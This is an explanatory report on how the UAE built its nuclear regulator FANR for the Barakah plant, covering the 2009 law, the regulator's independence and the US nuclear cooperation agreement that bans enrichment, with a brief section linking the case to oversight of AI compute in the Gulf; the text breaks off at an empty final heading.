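# How the United Arab Emirates built a nuclear regulator for the Barakah power plant, and what it suggests for overseeing AI compute in the Gulf

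## The Barakah plant and the task of its regulator

The Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR) is the nuclear regulator of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). A federal law created it in September 2009, when the country had no reactor, no reactor supplier and no nuclear workforce. By late 2026 FANR was overseeing four large reactors at Barakah, on the Gulf coast of Abu Dhabi, which supply about a quarter of the country's electricity. The UAE was the first newcomer to build a nuclear power plant in 27 years, according to *United Arab Emirates* (2022), a profile of the national programme by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), so it had little recent experience to copy. The IAEA, an intergovernmental body in Vienna, sets nuclear safety standards, reviews states' arrangements when they ask, and verifies that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. It does not license power plants,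 so a state that wants reactors needs its own regulator to do that.

### An oil federation and its electricity forecast

The UAE, founded in 1971, is a federation of seven emirates, each with its own ruler and local government. The Barakah plant is in Abu Dhabi, which has 86 per cent of the country's land and 95 per cent of its oil, according to *Nuclear Power in the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a country profile by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. The federal and Abu Dhabi governments both have responsibilities for nuclear power. The regulator, FANR, is a federal body under a federal law, while the plant's owner, the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC), belongs to Abu Dhabi.

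The UAE has some of the world's largest oil and gas reserves, so it had to explain why it wanted reactors. The government based its answer on energy studies it ran in 2007. Electricity use was climbing, and the country also needs electricity to desalinate seawater for drinking. The UAE Government's *National Report on Measures Taken by the United Arab Emirates* (2010), submitted under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, gives the central forecast that peak demand would rise by roughly 9 per cent a year, from 15,500 megawatts in 2008 to more than 40,000 by 2020.

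The studies then considered ways to meet that demand. Natural gas, which already generated nearly all the country's power, would cover only half of it, as World Nuclear News reported in *UAE launches nuclear policy to meet energy demand* (2008). Burning crude oil or diesel was feasible but expensive and dirty. Coal might have been cheaper, but the government ruled it out for environmental reasons and because the UAE would have had to import it. Renewables could supply 6 to 7 per cent of the capacity by 2020, an estimate the government later cut to about 4 per cent. That left nuclear power, which the studies also judged commercially competitive.

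The forecast turned out far too high. According to the IAEA profile, electricity production rose by 46 per cent between 2010 and 2020, from about 94 terawatt-hours to 138 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). Growth of 9 per cent a year would have more than doubled it. In the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Report* (2011), a team of foreign regulators praised the nuclear policy for resting on a "firm analysis of future demand", although testing the electricity forecast was not the purpose of their review.

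The UAE generated 169 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, of which nuclear supplied 39 and gas 120, according to the US government's energy statistics agency (EIA, 2026). Gas plants had produced about 131 in 2020, when the first reactor had only just started. Barakah has therefore covered the growth in demand since then and displaced some gas, a smaller role than filling the large supply gap that planners expected in 2007.

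### What the 2008 policy promised

The cabinet endorsed a nuclear policy in March 2008, and the government published it on 20 April. Officials had spent six months on the text. They consulted the IAEA and the governments of France, the United States, Britain, Russia, China, Japan, Germany and South Korea, according to MEED's *UAE unveils nuclear white paper* (2008). These included most of the countries that could have sold the UAE a reactor. Emirates 24/7 reported in *Nuclear white paper released* that the foreign minister, Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan, presented the white paper as an introduction to the programme for the international community and for the domestic bodies that would carry it out.

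The policy rests on six principles. The UAE committed itself to:

1. complete operational transparency;
2. the highest standards of non-proliferation, meaning the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading;
3. the highest standards of safety and security;
4. direct work with the IAEA, and conformity with its standards;
5. partnership with the governments and firms of "responsible nations", with help from expert organisations;
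6. a programme that it can sustain over the long term.

It would be hard to prove that anyone had broken most of these commitments, because nobody can say exactly what the highest standard is. The fourth is easier to check, because the IAEA publishes its standards and an outsider can compare a country's practice with them. The policy also made one definite promise, that the UAE would not enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel on its own territory. The 2009 law then made this promise binding.

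Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits readily. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of it, and most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent. The same equipment can enrich uranium to around 90 per cent, which is weapons material. Reprocessing dissolves used reactor fuel and chemically separates the plutonium it contains, which can go into fresh fuel or a bomb. ENEC's *The UAE Nuclear Energy Policy* describes enrichment and reprocessing as the parts of the fuel cycle that a state can most easily use for non-peaceful purposes.

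A country that does neither has to buy its fuel abroad. ENEC signed enrichment contracts with Urenco and Orano in Europe and Tenex in Russia. KEPCO Nuclear Fuel, a sister company of the plant's builder, makes the finished fuel in South Korea. It supplied fuel for the first 12 cycles (a cycle is the period a reactor runs between refuellings) and has now confirmed six more, according to World Nuclear News' *Korea to supply more nuclear fuel for Barakah* (2026).

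The government also chose to move faster than older advice recommended, which was for a newcomer to build up its own experts slowly and take each step in turn. The UAE started with contractors and experienced foreigners, did several steps in parallel, and planned to hand over to its own nationals later. The regulator would therefore start receiving applications very soon after it was set up.

### Four Korean reactors on the Gulf coast

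ENEC invited nine companies to express interest and shortlisted three bidders. A French group led by Areva offered its EPR design, and GE Hitachi offered its ABWR. The third bidder was a consortium led by Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) that included Samsung, Hyundai, Doosan and the American firm Westinghouse. ENEC announced on 27 December 2009 that the KEPCO consortium had won, three months after FANR was created and four days after ENEC itself was legally established. The contract was worth about $20.4 billion, much of it at a fixed price, and the consortium expected to earn another $20 billion from helping to run the plant over 60 years. According to World Nuclear Association, KEPCO said it won because its reactors had the best record of availability, cost the least and took the shortest time to build.

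The Korean design, the APR-1400, is a pressurised water reactor. Uranium fuel heats water kept under high pressure so that it doesn't boil. That water then heats a separate circuit, where steam drives a turbine. The design is derived from an American one, and the plant uses some American components, such as coolant pumps. This gave the United States a say in the project, because US law requires a cooperation agreement with the buyer's government before significant nuclear exports.

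Barakah lies about 300 kilometres west of Abu Dhabi city, somewhat closer to Qatar than to the capital. ENEC picked it from ten candidate sites. The plant was modelled on the Korean reactors Shin Kori 3 and 4, where the sea reaches 27°C. The sea at Barakah reaches about 35°C, so the builders had to fit larger heat exchangers and condensers.

In the table below, the construction dates come from the IAEA profile, the grid connections from the IAEA's reactor database (*United Arab Emirates*, 2025), and the remaining columns from the World Nuclear Association.

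| Unit | Construction began | Connected to the grid | Commercial operation, as first planned | Commercial operation, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | July 2012 | August 2020 | 2017 | April 2021 |
| 2 | April 2013 | September 2021 | 2018 | March 2022 |
| 3 | September 2014 | October 2022 | 2019 | February 2023 |
| 4 | July 2015 | March 2024 | 2020 | September 2024 |

Each unit entered service four years late, in part because FANR did not accept that the first unit's operator was ready. Together the reactors have a net capacity of 5,348 megawatts and generate about 40 terawatt-hours a year. The World Nuclear Association's *United Arab Emirates*, current to 1 October 2026, mentions proposals for further units but no approved programme.

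Nawah operates the plant, and Barakah One manages the project's finances. ENEC owns 82 per cent of each company and KEPCO owns the other 18 per cent. The project's financing came to $24.4 billion, of which Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance agreed to lend up to $16.2 billion. Another Abu Dhabi state company buys all the electricity. The emirate is therefore the plant's majority owner, main lender and customer, and a federal agency has to be able to refuse its requests.

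### Safety, security and safeguards

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which the UAE joined in July 2009, requires a state to have rules, a licensing system, inspections, and the power to enforce the rules and licence terms. A regulator provides these. It does not run the plant, and the operator remains responsible for keeping it safe. ENEC's *Nuclear Regulation* lists FANR's fields as safety, security, radiation protection and safeguards. Radiation protection means limiting the doses that workers and the public receive, and it can count as part of safety. The three remaining tasks differ mainly in what could go wrong and who would be to blame.

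Safety means preventing accidents and limiting the harm if one happens. The usual causes are faulty equipment, human error and natural hazards. A reactor's fuel continues to give off heat after shutdown, so the operator must keep cooling it with pumps that need electricity. Much of a safety review consists of asking what happens if a pump, valve or power line fails, and then what happens if its backup also fails.

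Security deals with people who intend harm, whether by stealing nuclear material, sabotaging the plant from inside or attacking it from outside. Security measures include guards, fences and background checks on staff. A single event can involve both safety and security. When a drone hit a generator at Barakah on 17 May 2026, unit 3 lost its outside power supply and depended on emergency diesel generators for about 24 hours, as the Arms Control Association reported in *Drone Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns* (2026).

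Safeguards are the reports, measurements and inspections the IAEA uses to check that a state is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. FANR is therefore in an unusual position for a regulator, because it must track all the nuclear material in the country and report on it to inspectors who are checking its own government. This work continues after fuel leaves a reactor, since used fuel contains plutonium and may stay in storage ponds at Barakah for up to 20 years.

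Besides overseeing the plant, FANR licenses the radiation sources that hospitals, laboratories and industrial firms use. Five bodies shared that work before 2009, and in 2006 IAEA experts found that the law did not clearly divide responsibility among them. FANR absorbed all five, and the IAEA team that visited in 2011 warned it to balance this everyday work against the demands of the reactors.

### Main dates, 2008 to 2026

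| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2008 | The UAE publishes its nuclear policy |
| September 2009 | The federal nuclear law creates FANR |
| December 2009 | Abu Dhabi establishes ENEC, which selects the KEPCO consortium |
| February 2010 | FANR issues its first licence to ENEC, for selecting a site |
| December 2010 | ENEC applies to build units 1 and 2 |
| July 2012 | FANR grants the licence and construction starts |
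| September 2014 | FANR licenses the construction of units 3 and 4 |
| May 2016 | ENEC sets up Nawah to operate the plant |
| February 2020 | FANR grants unit 1 its operating licence |
| April 2021 | Unit 1 enters commercial operation |
| September 2024 | Unit 4 enters commercial operation |
| May 2026 | A drone strike cuts outside power to unit 3 |
| October 2026 | An IAEA mission reports on the response to the strike |

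### Why the case comes up for AI

Gulf states now host large data centres filled with imported advanced chips, mostly of American design. These chips and the data centres that house them are called AI compute, the hardware on which developers train and run AI models. A government that permits the export of such chips will want to know whether they are still where the buyer said they would be, and who is using them. Someone in the host country has to be able to answer with records that a foreign official has reason to believe. One possible tool is a compute registry, an official record of who holds advanced AI chips, how many and where. FANR, the UAE's nuclear regulator, had to set up a record of that general kind for nuclear material, in a country that was importing the technology and most of the people who understood it. It did so while being watched by suppliers who could have refused to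 sell.

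## The 2009 nuclear law and the regulator's independence

Before 2009, the UAE regulated radiation under a 2002 federal law that covered medical and industrial sources but not reactors. In 2006, the Ministry of Energy's radiation department asked the IAEA to appraise the system. According to the IAEA team's 2011 account, the experts considered the law a comprehensive legal basis but found three problems. The roles of the five radiation bodies were unclear, the law did not cover the government's own use of radiation, and nobody had settled the purpose of the national Radiation Protection Committee.

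The 2008 nuclear policy promised a comprehensive law and a fully independent regulator but left the drafters much to decide. The emirates make their own laws alongside the federal ones, so Abu Dhabi could have regulated the plant under its own law. The government chose a federal law, which put the regulator under the federal government, while Abu Dhabi's government would own the reactors. The drafters wrote a new law and created a new regulator instead of amending the 2002 law and building on the existing bodies. They also kept the regulator out of every ministry so that no energy minister would have authority over it.

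The UAE had little experience drafting such technical legislation, so experts from the United States, Europe and Asia contributed ideas, and IAEA lawyers revised the draft. The government also sent it to France, South Korea, Russia and the United States, and took their comments into account. Companies from three of those countries were competing to build Barakah, so some of the advice came from governments with a commercial interest. This did not necessarily weaken the law, because a supplier's government also has reason to want a regulator it can trust.

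The result was the United Arab Emirates' *Federal Law by Decree No. 6 of 2009* (2009), which has 72 articles. Sources date it to 10 September, 23 September or 4 October, the last of these in MEED's *Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed issues nuclear decree* (2009). When the government announced the law, FANR had already been "under formation for the past year", according to The National's *New law sets UAE's nuclear age in motion*.

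### One regulator for seven emirates

The law repealed the 2002 act and gave existing licence holders twelve months to meet the new rules. Article 66 transferred the radiation department of the federal environment agency to FANR, with its laboratories, instruments and staff, who kept their seniority and benefits. The law also closed the gap over government use by defining "operator" to include government bodies as well as hospitals, companies and individuals. It applies even in the free zones, special districts exempt from many ordinary business rules, so an importer cannot avoid FANR by setting up in one.

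FANR's board then created a new Radiation Protection Committee, which first met in October 2011. FANR's director general chairs it, and the members come from the armed forces, several ministries, the customs authority, the health authorities of Abu Dhabi and Dubai, and other bodies. ENEC, the plant's owner, also has a seat, so it helps advise its own regulator, though only on radiation protection. The committee issues no licences.

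The 2011 reviewers were convinced that the merger was an improvement. FANR still had to coordinate with other agencies that dealt with public health, emergencies and the environment. It had signed or was negotiating 16 memoranda of understanding, some with these agencies and others with a university and organisations abroad.

### What FANR can demand of an operator

Article 4 makes FANR a public organisation with financial and administrative independence. It also gives FANR its own legal personality and balance sheet, so it can hold money and go to court in its own name. Article 6 gives it the sole power to issue, amend, suspend or revoke nuclear licences, and it must give reasons when it refuses one.

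Article 23 forbids anyone to carry out a "regulated activity" without a licence, and Article 25 lists the activities. For a power plant, they are site selection, site preparation, construction, commissioning (bringing the finished plant into working order and testing it), operation, closure and decommissioning. The list also covers holding, importing, exporting, transporting and storing radioactive material, and FANR can add to it by regulation. ENEC therefore needed FANR's permission at each stage, and permission to build a reactor did not allow ENEC to operate it. An operating licence can last up to 60 years.

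The burden of proof is on the applicant, who under Article 28 must submit "detailed evidence of Safety". FANR cannot simply file it. Article 32 requires its staff to understand the design and the safety ideas behind it, and to satisfy themselves that:

- the information demonstrates that the plant is safe;
- the information is accurate and sufficient;
- the technical solutions, especially novel ones, have been proven by experience, by testing or by "competent authorities".

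The last of these arguably allowed FANR to give weight to the work of the Korean regulators who had already examined the design.

An operator cannot pass its responsibility to a contractor, which mattered at Barakah because KEPCO's consortium did most of the work. The operator must also give FANR any information FANR considers necessary, even a supplier's trade secrets. FANR's inspectors can arrive unannounced. If an operator leaves a safety fault uncorrected, FANR must have it repaired at the operator's expense. If safety deteriorates, FANR must order the operator to cut back its activities. The board can suspend or revoke a licence when, for instance, a violation puts workers or the public in imminent danger.

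The criminal penalties look less carefully drafted. Running a nuclear facility without a licence carries up to a year in prison and a fine of 1 million to 10 million dirhams (up to about $2.7 million). Another article sets the same prison term but a fine of up to 50 million dirhams (about $13.6 million) for conducting any regulated activity without a licence. Operating a reactor is a regulated activity, so the most serious case falls under both articles, with two different maximum fines. Intentionally giving FANR false information in a licence application can also bring the higher fine.

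FANR can impose administrative fines for lesser breaches, but only under rules that the Cabinet has approved. The Cabinet approved a first list of fines in 2015 and issued a new one in October 2025, in *Cabinet Resolution No. (131) of 2025* (2025). It also cancelled the old list with effect from August 2015, citing "the non-collection of the fines". FANR apparently had no working system of administrative fines while ENEC was building and starting up all four reactors.

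The new fines are small next to the $24.4 billion it took to finance the plant. Refusing an inspector immediate access costs 20,000 dirhams (about $5,400), and exceeding a reactor's approved operating limits costs 300,000 (about $82,000). The fine doubles if the offender repeats the violation within six months. FANR can also seize material or close a facility for up to six months, and extend either measure once. The list takes effect nine months after publication, so no earlier than July 2026. In mid-2026 FANR was still writing the regulation that will govern how it uses these powers (Aletihad, 2026). FANR's main leverage over the operator has been its power to withhold a licence.

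### Emiratis decide and foreigners advise

FANR's board makes the licensing decisions. Under Article 10, it has a chairman, a deputy chairman and at least five other members. The Cabinet appoints them for renewable three-year terms. All must be "qualified nationals" of the UAE, though the law does not define "qualified" or require any member to know about reactors. Members may not take part in a regulated activity, directly or indirectly, or have a personal interest that conflicts with FANR's, but they can hold another government post.

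The board also issues regulations, adopts the budget and appoints the director general. It must meet at least once every two months and decides by majority, and the chairman has a casting vote. It can delegate any of its powers to the chairman or to a single member, but FANR must then publish a summary of that decision.

The director general runs FANR from day to day, reviews every licence application and recommends a decision to the board. He can attend board meetings but has no vote. The first director general was an American, William Travers, and most of the senior staff came from countries with long-established nuclear regulators. At the start, an Emirati board made the licensing decisions after safety reviews led by foreigners.

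This left the decision to UAE nationals when few of them could check the engineering behind it. It also meant the board could legally license a reactor against the advice of its own experts. Such a disagreement could easily stay private. Article 9 requires FANR to publish its reasons for granting or refusing a licence, but not the director general's recommendation. Article 12 bars board members, even after they leave, from taking a public position on anything that has come before the board unless the board agrees.

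### How far the law separates FANR from the government

Under the IAEA's safety standards, a regulator should be able to make decisions "without undue pressure or constraint", but it need not be entirely separate from the rest of the state. The law clearly meets part of this test. FANR and ENEC are separate bodies under separate laws, and the decree that created ENEC left the nuclear law's requirements in force. No article of the law lets a ministry issue a nuclear licence or overrule FANR on one.

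The separation is weaker at the top. The regulator, FANR, belonged to the federal government and the plant's owner, ENEC, to the government of Abu Dhabi, but Sheikh Khalifa bin Zayed Al Nahyan headed both governments. As President of the UAE, he signed the law that created FANR, and three months later, as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, he created ENEC by decree.

The federal government also controls the appointments. Board members serve three-year terms and need the Cabinet's approval for a second. Three years is short for a programme in which more than nine years passed between ENEC's application to build unit 1 and the unit's operating licence. The Cabinet can replace a member for incapacity, a criminal conviction or misconduct, but also for conduct that "contravenes the interests of the Authority", which could describe almost any unwelcome decision.

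FANR also depends partly on the government for money. Under Article 18, its funds come from the government, from its own work, and from gifts, grants and loans that do not conflict with its objectives. The Cabinet sets the licence fees, on the board's proposal, and endorses the audited accounts. In 2011 the IAEA team found that FANR drew up three-year budgets to meet general objectives set by the government, and that the Department of Finance examined the budget "in some detail". The board had approved a plan to raise most of FANR's money from licence fees. This would make FANR less dependent on ministers, although a large share of the fees would come from a state company.

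The main decision also came before FANR had issued any licences. The 2008 policy described nuclear power as one of several options under evaluation, but ENEC chose its builder in December 2009. If FANR had later refused a licence, it would have disrupted a $20.4 billion contract.

France and South Korea also have state regulators overseeing nuclear companies that the state controls, so state ownership alone doesn't show that a regulator is weak. A better test is whether people outside the government can challenge its decisions, and the UAE law gives them very little opportunity to do so. It doesn't provide for public hearings on a licence or require FANR to report to a legislature. FANR must consider comments from interested parties when it writes regulations, but not when it licenses a reactor.

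The right of appeal is just as narrow. An applicant can ask for a review of a decision, but the request goes to the same board that made it. People living near the plant have no right of appeal under the law. The 2011 reviewers could find no route to a court or other third party, and suggested that the government create or clarify one. The law does not expressly exclude the courts, since the director general represents FANR before them, but it gives nobody a specific right to bring a case. Under the 2025 resolution on fines, anyone fined can likewise complain to FANR, and the complaint fails if FANR does not answer within 30 working days.

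Publication makes up for some of this. FANR must give the public access to its licences, regulations and penalties, and to summaries of its inspections. It published safety evaluation reports on the construction of all four reactors, according to *UAE preparing for the era of Nuclear Power Supply* (2015), an article by the law firm Al Tamimi & Company. A foreign specialist can read these and look for weak reasoning. But FANR decides what is too confidential to release, and a reader who finds a mistake has no formal way to make FANR respond.

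### Two English versions of the law

Some of these points are hard to state exactly because two English texts of the law are in circulation, and they differ in places that affect FANR's independence. The UN Environment Programme hosts one, and the government's legislation portal hosts the other, as the United Arab Emirates' *Federal Decretal Law No. (6) of 2009* (2009).

| Subject | UN-hosted text | Government portal |
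|---|---|---|
| FANR's aim (Article 4) | To "regulate and develop" the nuclear sector | To "regulate" it |
| Withholding information (Article 9) | When FANR considers it confidential or harmful | The same, but only when the public interest requires it |
| Annual report (Article 11) | The chairman reports to the Minister of Presidential Affairs | No such duty |
| Replacing the director general (Article 16) | Grounds include "requirements of public interest" | No such ground |

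The first difference matters because a regulator that also has to develop an industry may be reluctant to restrain it. The last matters because "public interest" could justify removing almost anyone. A translator might choose a different word but would not normally omit a whole clause, so the two texts may be based on different drafts. The 2011 reviewers described the annual reporting duty as it appears in the UN-hosted version. They found the arrangement acceptable because that ministry coordinates the government's work and does not run energy policy.

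Amendments probably do not explain the differences. Neither text marks any, and in October 2025 the Cabinet cited the law without the words "as amended", which it added to two other laws in the same list. However, the government was working towards a review of the law by about 2022.

### What the IAEA team could judge in 2011

Thirteen regulators from twelve countries examined FANR in December 2011. To assess its independence, they interviewed staff at FANR and ENEC and compared FANR with regulators elsewhere. FANR's managers told them that safety would come first even if it delayed the programme, and gave evidence that they were working independently of the construction plan. A representative of the board agreed. The team concluded that FANR's "effective independence" was "high and satisfactory".

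Later in the same report, the team was more guarded, calling FANR's independence satisfactory as far as it could assess. ENEC wanted to pour the first concrete on 1 July 2012. The reviewers asked whether FANR could hire staff fast enough to regulate the work, and how people would react to a delay if FANR was not convinced that the plant was safe. They accepted that both questions were still hypothetical. FANR had issued ENEC three licences, for choosing the site, preparing it and doing limited construction, but had not yet decided whether ENEC could build a reactor. The finding is good evidence of how the law was designed and what FANR's managers intended. It could not show how they would behave when refusing a licence became expensive. FANR faced that test years later, over the operating licence for unit 1.

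On 7 June 2026 the President appointed Hamad Al Kaabi director general by federal decree, with the rank of a ministry undersecretary, Aletihad reported. Article 14 gives that choice to the board. The rule may have changed after October 2025, or the President may fill posts of that rank regardless of an agency's own law. Either way, the board's power to choose its chief executive now looks weaker than the 2009 text suggests.

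Al Kaabi had been the board's deputy chairman and had represented the UAE abroad on nuclear energy, according to Madhyamam's *UAE appoints Hamed Al Kaabi as nuclear regulator chief*. He became the country's permanent representative to the IAEA in 2008, and he met the IAEA's reviewers in 2011 to discuss FANR's board. Article 10 does not forbid a board member from holding both roles, because its ban covers regulated activities and personal interests, not government service.

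## Giving up enrichment and reprocessing, and the agreement with the United States

The law that created FANR also bans enrichment and reprocessing in the UAE, so FANR cannot license a plant that does either. The government had made the same commitment twice before the law appeared in September 2009, first in its nuclear policy of April 2008 and then in an agreement with the United States signed on 21 May 2009.

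These commitments differ mainly in how easily the UAE could drop them. The 2008 policy was a statement of intent, and the cabinet could have replaced it. The law binds everyone in the country, including ENEC, but the UAE can amend its own laws. The agreement is the only one the UAE cannot change without US consent.

The cooperation agreement that American suppliers needed is called a 123 agreement, after the section of the US Atomic Energy Act that governs it. Section 123 sets nine standard conditions, which the Arms Control Association (2026) lists in a guide to the newer US agreement with Saudi Arabia. They include IAEA safeguards, physical protection of nuclear material, and US consent before a partner enriches or reprocesses material obtained under the agreement. None of the nine requires a partner to give up enrichment altogether.

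### How the ban entered the text

The first versions of the agreement did not ban enrichment or reprocessing. Howard Berman, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Richard Lugar, the senior Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, argued that an early draft would not stop the UAE from enriching uranium. The two governments signed a tighter text on 15 January 2009, five days before President George W. Bush left office. It apparently let the United States end the agreement if the UAE acquired enrichment or reprocessing plants, but still did not forbid them.

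The Obama administration and the UAE then reopened the text. In April 2009 Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, and Steven Chu, the energy secretary, told President Obama that the main purpose was to add an explicit ban on enrichment and reprocessing. Their memorandum and the final text are in the White House's *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009), which Obama sent to Congress on the day of signing. Congress had 90 days of session to block the agreement but did not. It entered into force on 17 December 2009, ten days before ENEC announced that the KEPCO consortium would build Barakah.

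### What the UAE may not do

The ban is in Article 7. It covers the whole territory of the UAE, whoever supplied the equipment. The UAE may not possess a "sensitive nuclear facility", which the agreement defines as one designed or used primarily for:

- enriching uranium;
- reprocessing used fuel;
- producing heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium and so make plutonium without any enrichment;
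- making fuel that contains plutonium.

Article 7 also rules out activities "for, or relating to" enrichment or reprocessing, which seems wide enough to cover a research laboratory. The UAE may not alter plutonium, used fuel or uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more, except by irradiating them in a reactor. It needs US agreement to examine used fuel in a laboratory if the examination would alter the fuel.

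Other articles limit what the United States can supply. It cannot transfer enrichment or reprocessing plants, their critical components or the sensitive technology behind them. Any uranium it sends must be enriched to less than 20 per cent, apart from small samples, and the quantity must match what the reactors need. The UAE cannot pass American material or equipment to another country without US consent.

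The UAE can still mine uranium, convert natural uranium from one chemical form to another, and make ordinary uranium fuel. The agreement lists uranium exploration as a field of cooperation. The ban applies to activities in the UAE's territory, so it does not appear to stop an Emirati company from investing in an enrichment plant abroad.

The UAE can also send used fuel to France or Britain for reprocessing under an annex called the agreed minute, which has the same legal force as the articles. It must notify the United States of each shipment and cannot take back the recovered plutonium without further US agreement. The material must stay within Euratom, the European nuclear authority. Britain has since left Euratom, so sending fuel there would presumably need new terms.

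The UAE agreed not to enrich uranium, but it did not renounce the legal right to do so. Most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy. Article 12 of the UAE's agreement with the United States preserves that right, and Article 4 calls the UAE's decision "voluntary". The UAE could therefore give up enrichment without conceding that other countries had no right to it.

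### The consequences of a breach

If the UAE materially violates Article 7, the United States can stop cooperating, terminate the agreement on 90 days' written notice, and demand the return of what it supplied and any plutonium produced with it. The same remedies apply if the UAE breaks the rules on storage, security, safeguards or peaceful use, or detonates a nuclear device.

The United States must first consider whether the breach was deliberate. If it was not, and the UAE can correct it, the United States must try to give the UAE a reasonable time to do so. The United States must also pay a fair market price for anything it takes back.

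The agreement runs for 30 years, to December 2039. Under Article 17, the ban continues after the agreement ends for as long as any covered material or equipment remains in the country, unless the two governments agree that it is no longer usable. A reactor's operating licence can last up to 60 years, so the UAE cannot expect the ban to lapse in 2039.

The right of return would be awkward to use because removing a coolant pump from a working reactor, or shipping out years of used fuel, would take a long time. A halt to spare parts and technical support would probably hurt sooner. The agreement also covers American items in Barakah only if the UAE has confirmed to the United States that they are covered. This rule includes items delivered through a third country such as South Korea.

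Even without a breach, Washington can also have plutonium and enriched uranium covered by the agreement moved to the United States or a third country if exceptional circumstances raise proliferation concerns. American negotiators modelled this clause on their 1981 agreement with Egypt.

### The Additional Protocol as a condition of exports

The UAE's safeguards agreement with the IAEA, in force since 2003, included a small quantities protocol, which suspends most routine reporting and inspection in a country with very little nuclear material. The agreed minute required the UAE to end that exemption and bring into force an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and wider access to look for undeclared activity. The UAE had to do both before the United States licensed any nuclear exports under their agreement.

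Obama told Congress that no earlier US agreement had contained this condition. It is stronger than a promise to ratify later, because the supplier does not have to press the buyer to sign after delivery. Dale Klein, chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US regulator, wrote in March 2009 that the UAE was at an early stage in building its legal and technical infrastructure. He wrote that the commission would also have to be satisfied on every licensing criterion before it could issue an export licence.

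The agreement also requires the two governments to arrange an equivalent system if the IAEA stops applying safeguards for any reason. Until they do, the United States can review plant designs, require records and send its own inspectors, whom the UAE cannot unreasonably reject. Even while IAEA safeguards apply, the United States can ask for a report on all the material covered by the agreement.

### The equal-terms clause

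The last part of the agreed minute addresses the risk that the UAE's neighbours might later avoid the restrictions it was accepting. In it, the United States confirms that its terms for the UAE "shall be no less favorable in scope and effect" than those it gives any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. This clause, too, follows the Egyptian agreement.

If a neighbour gets better terms, the UAE can ask for full details. The United States must provide them as far as US law and its agreement with the neighbour allow. The UAE can then ask for consultations on "the possibility of amending" its own agreement so that the terms are equal again.

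The UAE's terms therefore do not improve automatically. The clause sets no deadline for the consultations and does not oblige the United States to accept a particular amendment. Any amendment needs the consent of both governments and another review by Congress. The UAE could still make a strong case, because it has a written assurance that the terms would stay equal. But the clause covers only agreements with Middle Eastern states, so the UAE cannot invoke it over concessions to South Korea, for example.

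### What each side gained

The UAE gave up enrichment and reprocessing, which it had no announced plan to pursue. Its 2008 policy already proposed buying fuel abroad, and Clinton and Chu told Obama that Article 7 would make this policy a legal obligation. In return, the UAE could import American reactors and technology, and the American components in the Korean design.

The promise on fuel was weaker because it does not oblige the United States to deliver anything. Under Article 4 the United States "shall endeavor" to take all necessary and feasible steps to keep fuel supplies reliable, and it will "consider" helping with used fuel. ENEC's security of supply has come mainly from its commercial contracts.

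The UAE also needed political acceptance in Congress, which was harder to win. Stein (2009), in *U.S. – UAE Nuclear Cooperation*, recorded lingering concerns about the country's human rights record, lax export controls and relationship with Iran, although he thought Congress was unlikely to vote against the agreement. Dubai's port was a particular worry because it handles a lot of cargo bound for other countries, including Iran, and because the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had moved parts for enrichment machines through it.

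Giving up enrichment and reprocessing did little to stop controlled parts from passing through the port. A trader can ship them through a country that has no enrichment plant, so the UAE had to address that concern by enforcing export controls. UAE officials said that cooperation with the United States had led to several joint operations to intercept cargo, according to *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation* (2010), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress. Those officials represented the government whose controls were in question. Supporters of the agreement emphasised the ban instead. In *Senate Hearing 111-331*, the record of an October 2009 hearing, one speaker stressed that the UAE's commitment was "not merely a pledge" because Article 7 of the agreement explicitly prohibited enrichment and reprocessing.

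### Gold standard or cheap promise

American politicians and arms control specialists came to call the UAE's terms the "gold standard". Strictly, the phrase means an agreement in which a country permanently gives up enrichment and reprocessing. Members of Congress often include the Additional Protocol as well, although the United States pressed countries to adopt that protocol before it began asking them to give up enrichment and reprocessing, and continued to do so after administrations moved away from that demand.

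The name is reasonable, because no earlier partner had accepted such an obligation in a US agreement of this type. The ban covers every facility in the country and outlasts the agreement. NTI, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear risks, published an article calling the agreement an "evolutionary step forward" from those the United States already had with countries such as Egypt and Morocco. Obama told Congress that the agreement could serve as a model for the region.

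But the UAE gave up very little by making the promise. It had no enrichment industry to close and no large uranium mines to supply one. Four reactors would hardly have justified building an enrichment plant when several foreign companies were willing to sell the service. The agreement also confirmed a decision the government had announced a year earlier. The government did lose the option of changing its mind, which might have become valuable if Iran or another neighbour built up its own capacity. The equal-terms clause gave it some protection against that.

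The ban is useful to other countries even though the UAE gave up little by accepting it. A later UAE government might want to enrich uranium, and the agreement would make that harder. The fact that the UAE gave up so little helps to explain why so few other countries have followed. Taiwan accepted a similar ban in its 2014 agreement, but it too depended heavily on American goodwill.

Saudi Arabia had seemed likely to follow the UAE. In 2008 it and Bahrain made preliminary agreements with Washington not to pursue sensitive nuclear technologies (Arms Control Association, 2009). Saudi officials later refused the UAE's terms. According to The Cipher Brief, they pointed to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and asked why Washington would deny an ally what it allowed a hostile government. By 2023 the Saudi energy minister was saying that the kingdom planned to develop the entire nuclear fuel cycle,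 including low-enriched uranium for export. Given those plans, Saudi Arabia would give up much more by accepting Article 7 than the UAE did.

American policy towards existing partners has also become less strict. The United States gave Japan advance consent to reprocess used fuel. Its agreement with South Korea allows enrichment below 20 per cent if a joint commission approves. The United States long opposed South Korea's use of that option, but President Trump reversed the policy in November 2025. The two governments are now negotiating the scope of a South Korean programme, which would not include American enrichment technology. South Korea, which built Barakah, may therefore gain the ability to enrich uranium, which the UAE has given up.

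### The Saudi agreement in December 2026

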